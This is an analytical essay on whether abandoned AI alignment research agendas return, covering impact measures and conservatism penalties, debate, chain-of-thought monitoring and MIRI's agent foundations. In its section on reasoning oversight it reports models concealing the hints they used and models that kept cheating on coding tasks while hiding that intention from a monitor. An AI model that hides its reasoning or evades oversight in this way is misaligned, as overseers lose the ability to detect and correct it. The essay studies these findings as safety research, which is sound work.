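Gavin's arrow to power aversion is partly right. AUP penalises an agent for becoming more able to achieve its goals, so it discourages gathering power, as *Low impact agency* points out. Turner's research also moved in that direction. But he worked on the two subjects at the same time for almost three years and stopped both in June 2022, before Gavin published his list. He told the same commenter that even the power-seeking research was unlikely to be decisive for alignment.

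### Descendants and lookalikes

New research on limiting what agents do is easy to find in 2025 and 2026, but much of it would exist even if nobody had proposed an impact measure. We count a paper as a descendant if it cites the earlier work and has a component that does the same job as an impact measure.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) passes easily. The agent imagines how an action would change the value of its situation under several reward functions, compares that with doing nothing at that step, and receives a penalty for the average loss. The paper cites Krakovna and Turner for the do-nothing baseline. It keeps that baseline, one of Turner and colleagues' two main choices, but drops the other, which was to penalise gains as well as losses. Penalising only losses is the design that failed the shutdown test in 2019.

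*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* is the most important case, because it adapts AUP to language-model agents. It identifies three weaknesses in the original: someone has to compute the best achievable value of every auxiliary goal, there is no principled way to choose λ, and there is no guarantee about how often harm occurs. It deals with the first by replacing the values Qᵢ with scores qᵢ from any set of overseers, such as smaller models. The agent picks the action with the highest

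U(s, a) − λ Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

where U is its own rating of the action and a₀ is a cautious default, such as doing nothing. If the scores are Q-values, the sum is exactly Turner's penalty before scaling.

To choose λ, the method adjusts it after every action:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α).

Here ℓₜ is the observed harm, from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm the operator will tolerate, and η is the step size. With α at 0.05 and η at 1, one full violation raises λ by 0.95 and each harmless action lowers it by 0.05. So 19 harmless actions cancel one violation, which keeps the long-run rate at about one in twenty.

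In tests on a modified set of software-repair tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that had been deliberately misaligned. In text-based games, the method greatly reduced ethical violations while preserving reward. Violation rates were close to the targets in both settings.

However, the guarantee depends on somebody noticing harm soon after the action, and the hardest side effects are the ones nobody is looking for. AUP's penalty didn't need anyone to recognise harm. The guarantee also assumes that falling back on the default is safe, which is true for an agent editing code but not for one driving a car.

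*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) is more distantly related to impact measures. It studies language-model agents that do favours for one team at the expense of another that isn't present. It cites earlier work on side effects and adds an explicit penalty for harmful favours. Among favours set up as traps, the harm rate fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% compared with 77.5%. This is the old trade-off between safety and usefulness in a new setting. Automatic reports of what an earlier change had broken seemed to help agents find safer ways to keep granting favours. The paper uses the idea of a penalty but little of the original method, since its penalty covers one kind of harm that the researchers had already identified, while impact measures were meant to make listing harms unnecessary.

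*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) would turn up in a search for "impact", but it shouldn't be counted as work on impact measures. It grades agents by how much they can change their environment, from observation only to comprehensive impact, in order to classify them for governance. The scale doesn't penalise actions or compare them with inaction.

### The verdict

The percentages below are judgements, not calculations.

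| Unit | State | Confidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem: agents doing damage that their instructions don't mention | Active | 95% | Several years without new work on agents' side effects under any name |
| The method: penalising change compared with doing nothing | Absorbed | 65% | New work on the penalty for its own sake would make it active. A test showing that the overseers' scores work just as well without the comparison would suggest it is dormant |
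| The name "impact measure" | Abandoned | 70% | A new project or a funder's call that uses it for work someone plans to do |

The method is the hardest to classify, but "absorbed" fits better than "active". Although a paper from May 2026 extends the formula, it is framed as work on scalable oversight and uses the penalty as one part of a larger system. Neither of its authors appears on the earlier projects in the count, so a search that followed Turner and Krakovna would have missed it. Confidence is only 65% because the classification rests mainly on this one paper.

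The method would probably be dormant if nobody were using it. Turner has described a use for it that he still finds plausible, but he hasn't said he intends to work on it or what would bring him back.

The term "impact measures" now appears mainly in accounts of past research. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* uses it for earlier papers and calls its own approach "conservatism", so a newcomer who searches only for the old term could easily miss the work most similar to that earlier research.

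## How long to wait, and how often stopped agendas return

Anyone applying the gap test at the end of 2024 would have judged impact measures abandoned, but new projects then appeared. One case could be luck. The Shallow Reviews allow a rough check because they list agendas as silent or inactive at known dates, and later editions show what happened to them.

### What became of the agendas on the old lists

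The audit covers 24 entries. Seventeen come from the Graveyard in the 2023 *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* and five from the Graveyard in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*. The other two are agendas that the 2024 edition listed as having no public outputs that year. An entry counts as having later work if anyone later published work that does what the entry describes, under any name. Most of the evidence comes from the 2025 review by Arb Research, which runs to 30 November 2025. For impact measures, the count in the previous section runs to October 2026.

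Eight of the 24 entries name a team, an organisation or one group's project rather than an idea. They make up three of the 17 entries from 2023 and all five in the 2024 Graveyard. They include the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford that closed in 2024, and several former teams at OpenAI. None of the eight came back in its old form, but with so few cases the true rate of return could be as high as a third. Some of the people moved elsewhere. For example, the 2024 Graveyard includes David Krueger's lab at Cambridge, but the same edition has a live entry for his lab at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal.

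The remaining 16 entries name ideas.

| Entry | The idea | Later record | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Externalised reasoning oversight | Reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions | 17 outputs in 2025 under "chain of thought monitoring" | Returned |
| Impact measures | Penalising unnecessary change | Three projects in 2025 and 2026 | Returned |
| Debate | Two models argue before a weaker judge | 6 outputs in 2025 | Never stopped |
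| Automated semantic interpretability | Software that proposes what parts of a network mean | 5 outputs in 2025 under "AI explanations of AIs" | Never stopped |
| Provably beneficial AI | Agents that learn what people want and know they may be wrong | 5 outputs in 2025 under "assistance games" | Never stopped |
| Oracle AI | Systems that only answer questions | Most language models fit the description | Part of something larger |
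| Tool AI | Software that people operate, with no goals of its own | Language models with an interface fit it | Part of something larger |
| Aligning narrowly superhuman models | Supervising models that beat their overseers at one task | Continued within scalable oversight | Part of something larger |
| Amplification | The amplify-and-distil loop | Nothing since 2020 that clearly develops it | No return |
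| HCH | A person consulting copies of themselves | One output in 2024 from a suggested successor, which has no entry in 2025 | No return |
| Quantilizers | Picking at random from the better options, not always the best | Only neighbouring work on mild optimisation | No return |
| Market-making | One model predicts what a person will end up believing while another tries to change it | None found | No return |
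| Logical inductors | Rules for giving probabilities to unproved mathematical statements | None found | No return |
| Ambitious value learning | Learning everything that people value | None found | No return |
| Robots that communicate their objectives | Helping people predict what a robot will do | None found | No return |
| Tensor Programs | A theory of very wide neural networks | None found | No return |

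Five of the 16 ideas, or 31%, have later work that fits the entry. The 95% confidence interval is 11% to 59%.

Three of those five hadn't stopped when Gavin put them in the Graveyard, so they look like revivals only if you read the Graveyard by itself. The 2023 review also has a live entry on reward learning that aims at "provably beneficial systems", and it lists 2023 papers on debate and on using larger models to interpret smaller ones.

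Ten ideas seem to have really stopped, excluding those three and the three that Gavin described as living on in something larger. Two of the ten came back, which is 20%, with an interval of 3% to 56%. The ten had about 16 years of follow-up between them, so there was roughly one return for every eight years that an agenda spent on a list. With only two returns, the true rate could be below 2% a year or above 40%. The two cases show that stopped agendas can return, but they are too few to estimate how long to wait.

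The figures also depend on how borderline cases are counted. Counting work on mild optimisation as a return of quantilizers would raise the share from two in ten to three in ten. The compilers searched much more widely in 2025 than in 2023, which makes returns easier to find. But two years is a short follow-up for theoretical work, so some of the eight ideas marked "no return" may still come back.

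### Externalised reasoning oversight: revival or resemblance?

In 2023, Anthropic's plan for externalised reasoning oversight was to train models that always print their actual reasoning in English. Developers would then give negative reward for reasoning that seemed dangerous, or discard models that engaged in it. The 2023 review listed two researchers, Tamera Lanham and Ansh Radhakrishnan, and two outputs on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. The 2024 edition listed the agenda as silent. A year later, Arb Research counted 17 outputs on monitoring chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before answering, and estimated 10 to 100 full-time workers.

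The two agendas clearly do the same job, since both use the written reasoning to catch deception before it causes harm. The 2023 and 2025 entries have no names in common, but review entries list only some of the people involved. Radhakrishnan is a co-author of one of the 17 outputs, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic.

That paper follows up on the 2023 question about faithfulness. The researchers put hints about the answer into test questions and looked for cases where a model used the hint. In those cases, the model's written reasoning mentioned using the hint about 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Someone reading only the written reasoning would therefore often miss what influenced the answer.

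The other half of the 2023 plan, negative reward, has fared worse, and many current researchers would advise against it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) tried penalising a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. With a strong enough penalty, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Arb Research's description of the agenda now includes a warning that reasoning may become obscured "under optimization pressure".

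The monitoring half of the externalised reasoning oversight agenda revived, with at least one of the same people, but the training half did not. A simple yes or no to whether the agenda came back would therefore be misleading.

The models changed after 2023, when researchers mostly had to prompt a model to reason in writing and it could often have answered without doing so. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. Companies then had a lot of written reasoning to monitor, and the models seemed to need this reasoning on hard tasks.

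The idea may also have seemed inactive partly because related work had a different label. The 2024 edition has a live entry for a related proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo, in which one model reasons, another presents the answer, and a paraphraser rewrites the reasoning to remove any hidden code. The entry lists one output and about one full-time worker. On a strict reading, only Anthropic's version of the idea had stopped, which would leave impact measures as the only clear return out of nine.

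### MIRI's agent foundations: the team ended and the subject continued

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, spent years on agent foundations, the attempt to define mathematically what an agent is and what it would mean to align one. By 2024 it had become a policy organisation, and that year's review put "MIRI Agent Foundations" in the Graveyard, with a note that some of the people were still working on alignment elsewhere. The 2025 review lists 10 outputs under agent foundations and 4 more under tiling agents.

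MIRI worked on tiling from early on. Tiling is the problem of how an agent could build a successor, or modify itself, and be confident that its goals will survive, when the successor may do the same again. This is difficult because a consistent formal system of the usual kind can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that relies on proofs has trouble justifying trust in a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

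Two of the four tiling outputs are by Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI, so one of the same people continued this part of the work. The agent foundations entry lists Demski and Sam Eisenstat, another former MIRI researcher, but the titles it gives are by others, including four that Cole Wyeth wrote or co-wrote and two that Alex Altair wrote. Eisenstat's 2025 work on how minds form concepts appears under "natural abstractions", as does a paper led by Scott Garrabrant, also formerly of MIRI. Someone who checked only the agent foundations entry would underestimate how much the old team was still producing.

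Work on this subject continued without a gap, so this isn't a revival. The 2024 edition lists active work by Altair's group, Eisenstat and others under headings such as "understanding agency". "Agent foundations" became a separate heading in 2025, so a rise from no outputs to ten would reflect how the compilers grouped the papers. The team no longer exists as a unit, but people are still working on the problem. It is harder to tell from a list of titles whether MIRI's particular methods survive, and finding out would require reading the papers.

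In a passage that closes the 2025 review, Demski writes that research partnerships tend to start as a common project and slowly drift apart over disagreements of taste. Then, one spring, a conversation with Garrabrant much like their earlier ones began to affect his own research, which a publication count wouldn't have predicted.

### How debate came back

Debate has the best-documented recovery of the agendas in the audit. Its difficult period began in late 2020, three years before Gavin listed it in the Graveyard, and was ending by the time he did, so the listing had little to do with the recovery.

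Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Their theoretical argument concerns a judge who can do only a limited amount of checking. With a single adviser, this judge can settle problems whose answers have a short proof, but with two perfect debaters the judge can settle a far larger class. That class includes problems where the complete argument would be a tree too large for anybody to read, because the judge follows only the disputed path down the tree.

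"AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits for its experiment because no available language model could argue well. Two agents saw the whole image and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a classifier trained to recognise digits from very few pixels. One agent argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. With six pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% for pixels chosen at random.

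Barnes and Christiano described the main setback in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (December 2020), after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a flaw neither side can find. For example, the dishonest debater might claim that an enormous number is prime, divide the possible factors into 1,000 ranges, and claim that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater may know from a quick test that the number isn't prime but not know which range contains a factor, because factors of large numbers are extremely hard to find. Picking a range at random has about a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the flaw. Questioning the dishonest debater doesn't help, because that debater doesn't know which range it is either.

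In this example, the honest side could show the judge the quick test, but harder questions may have no such shortcut. Without one, a judge who accepts long arguments in which nobody can find a fault lets dishonest debaters win, but rejecting those arguments means rejecting many honest ones too, and debate loses much of its advantage over a single adviser.

Experiments with people were also discouraging. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people written arguments for competing answers, along with rebuttals, but this didn't make them more accurate. An observer in late 2022 would have seen a known theoretical flaw, a negative experiment and few new papers. For most silent agendas, the evidence of abandonment never gets much stronger than that.

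The results improved within a year. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters who had read a story and judges who had not. The debaters could quote passages, and the judges could ask questions over several rounds. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar test with language models as the debaters.

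| Experiment | Judge | Comparison | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Image classifier | Six random pixels | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People | One adviser, who may be dishonest | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | People | No help | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Weaker language model | No help | 48% | 76% |

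The gains in the table aren't comparable with each other, because one adviser is a tougher comparison than no help. In all three experiments, the debaters can also see something the judge can't, which favours debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included tasks without hidden information, such as mathematics questions. Debate still beat a single adviser, but the results were mixed against a judge answering alone. These mixed results are probably more relevant, because an advanced AI system's advantage over its overseers may come mostly from better reasoning and not from access to a hidden text.

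None of this dealt with obfuscated arguments, which *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) addresses by giving the two sides different jobs. The prover breaks a claim into smaller ones. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, without having to find a flaw. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. In the prime number example, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 ranges a 99.9% chance of containing no factor and still believe that one of them contains one. The dishonest prover doesn't know which estimate is wrong, so it has no good one to challenge.

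To achieve this, the protocol assumes that an honest prover has stable arguments for true claims, meaning that small changes to the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. A proof with 1,000 steps that must all hold isn't stable. If each step has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the whole proof has only a 37% chance. Honest provers therefore need arguments with some redundancy, and nobody has shown that most important true claims have them. The 2020 problem remains unsolved, but it is now narrower and researchers can investigate it.

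Other evidence from 2025 is mixed. Arb Research lists an experiment in which debates helped people assess controversial claims. It also lists *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025), which estimated how often a weaker overseer would succeed against a much stronger model in several games. Debate had the highest success rate, but only about 52%. The evidence for 2026 is thinner. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes debate, which suggests that people still know the idea but not that anyone ran a new experiment.

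Three things seem to have made the work possible again. Language models became good enough to argue, so researchers no longer needed to use pixels in place of arguments or pay people for every debate. Reading-comprehension tests with long texts gave them questions that were hard for a judge but had known answers, which Ought had struggled to find. And Irving kept working on the theory, with collaborators at Google DeepMind and later at the UK's AI Security Institute. The first two would have helped anyone, but without Irving's work, there might well have been no progress on the obfuscated-arguments problem after 2020.

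Gavin's entry shows how hard this was to see at the time. The 2023 review listed externalised reasoning oversight as one of the new names for debate. A year later, externalised reasoning oversight was on the silent list, while experiments on debate continued under the old name.

### Papers that science recognised late

Alignment is too young and too small a field to give a reliable estimate of how often stopped agendas return, so this section looks at science as a whole. In *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) studied the citation histories of 22 million papers from more than a century. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that attracts little notice for years and then becomes widely cited.

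Earlier studies had set cut-offs, such as a minimum number of quiet years, and concluded that long-ignored papers that later became highly cited were rare. Ke and colleagues replaced the cut-offs with a "beauty coefficient". They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its most-cited year. For each year in between, they measured how far the actual citations fell below the line and divided that by the year's citations (or by one, if there were none). They then added up the results. The coefficient is large when a paper was nearly ignored for a long time and then rose to a high peak.

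Suppose a paper has no citations in its first year, one in each of the next nine years, and 20 in the year after that. The line rises by two citations a year, so the shortfalls are 1, 3, 5 and so on to 17, which add up to a coefficient of 81. A paper whose citations rise by exactly two a year reaches the same peak with a coefficient of zero.

Ke and colleagues found a continuous range of coefficients, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. They concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional. The study can't provide a percentage to compare with the audit's two in ten, because any percentage would depend on where one drew the boundary.

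Many of the most extreme cases of delayed recognition involve papers that became important outside the discipline they were published in. A 1958 paper by Hummers and Offeman on making graphite oxide became widely cited about half a century later, when researchers wanted a way to produce graphene. An old alignment method could likewise return in robotics, software engineering or economics, where a search of alignment forums wouldn't find it.

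Papers are only loosely comparable to agendas, though. A paper wakes up when others cite it, whether or not anyone continues the work, so amplification would look healthy in 2026 by this measure. Papers that never woke up also have low coefficients, so a list of the most striking cases doesn't show how many ignored papers deserved to be ignored.

### Can any amount of waiting be too long?

Philosophers of science argued about this question around 1970. Imre Lakatos, in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), thought that scientists were right not to drop a theory at the first failed prediction. He proposed judging a whole research programme, a series of theories with a shared core that its supporters protect by adjusting other assumptions. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which prove correct. It is degenerating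 if the adjustments only explain away failures.

A degenerating programme may recover, so Lakatos did not think its supporters had to give it up. One of his examples is William Prout's proposal of 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, seemed to refute it. A century later, chemists learned that natural chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes with weights close to 35 and 37. Prout's supporters had been missing a fact about what counts as a pure element, and they could not have discovered it in 1850 by weighing chlorine more carefully.

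Paul Feyerabend replied in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970) that a standard like this has no practical force without a time limit. If a failing programme may always recover, a scientist breaks no rule by staying with it for another year or by leaving. He also argued that any limit would be arbitrary, because the recovery might come just after it.

In *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1971), Lakatos accepted that his standard can be used to judge a programme but not to tell its researchers when to stop. In his view, they may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival overtakes it, as long as they admit how badly it has done and what they are risking. He added that journal editors may refuse their papers and foundations may refuse them money.

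The reply is only partly successful. Lakatos declined to advise researchers to stop, but editors and funders effectively tell them to when they refuse to publish or pay them, and he doesn't say how long to wait before refusing. His distinction is still useful for tracking agendas. An outsider can judge from an agenda's record whether it has done badly so far, but whether someone should go on with it also depends on how much risk that person is willing to take.

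Debate, for example, had a poor record at the end of 2022, but advising Irving to give it up would have been a mistake.

### A rule for dated verdicts

Feyerabend's objection applies to verdicts that are supposed to last. A verdict with a date on it doesn't have to settle whether an agenda will ever recover, only what state it was in when somebody checked. This suggests a working rule with three parts:

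1. Give the state, the unit it applies to, and the date of the latest evidence.
2. Write down what would change the verdict, in terms that an outsider could check.
3. Set a date to look again, and look sooner if the condition is met.

The gap test can help decide when a silence is long enough for a first verdict. If an agenda produced n outputs in its first t years, a steady rate becomes implausible at the usual 0.05 level after a silence of

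g = t(20^(1/n) − 1).

For an agenda with six outputs in three years, g is about 1.9 years. It is under a year with twelve outputs and more than ten years with two. The status of an agenda with few outputs could stay undecided for a decade, so writing to its authors is much better than waiting.

A first review after one year seems reasonable for experimental work on current models, and after two or three years for theory. The few known recoveries roughly fit these intervals. Externalised reasoning oversight was quiet for less than two years, debate struggled for about three, and impact measures went four years without a new project. If nothing has changed at the first review, doubling the interval keeps the agenda under review with little effort.

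The second part of the rule answers Feyerabend, provided the condition can count against the agenda. Otherwise, reviewers could keep waiting indefinitely. If the condition is met and nobody has returned to the idea by the next review, the label should change from "dormant" to "unknown", or to "abandoned" if the researchers confirm it.

Here is how the rule applies to four cases in October 2026. The conditions for the first, third and fourth are suggestions, because nobody involved has stated any.

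| Agenda and unit | Verdict | Latest evidence | What would change it | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification, as the method of Christiano's team | Replaced | His comment from 2021 | Someone trains a model by the amplify-and-distil loop with human overseers and reports the result | October 2028 |
| Google DeepMind's basic research on sparse autoencoders | Dormant | The team's statement of December 2025 | Significant progress on the core problems, which is the team's own condition | October 2027 |
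| Penalising dangerous-seeming reasoning | Unknown | Baker and colleagues, 2025 | An experiment in which the penalty doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions | October 2027 |
| Market-making | Unknown | Gavin's list of 2023 | A reply from Evan Hubinger, who proposed it, or a new experiment | When he replies, or October 2028 |

The second condition is the only one that comes from the researchers themselves, but it is the weakest because they decide what counts as "significant". A tracker could ask the team to name a task on which sparse autoencoders would have to beat simpler methods.

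The rule would have worked fairly well on debate. At the end of 2020, a tracker might have written that the method had stalled and needed either a protocol in which the honest side didn't have to find the flaw, or models good enough to argue. In 2022, the tracker would have found neither, and a new negative result. In 2024, they would have found models arguing well enough to help human judges, a year before the new protocol appeared. But those conditions are much easier to choose now than they would have been in 2020. A tracker who had written down only "better results with human debaters" would have anticipated the recovery but misidentified its cause.
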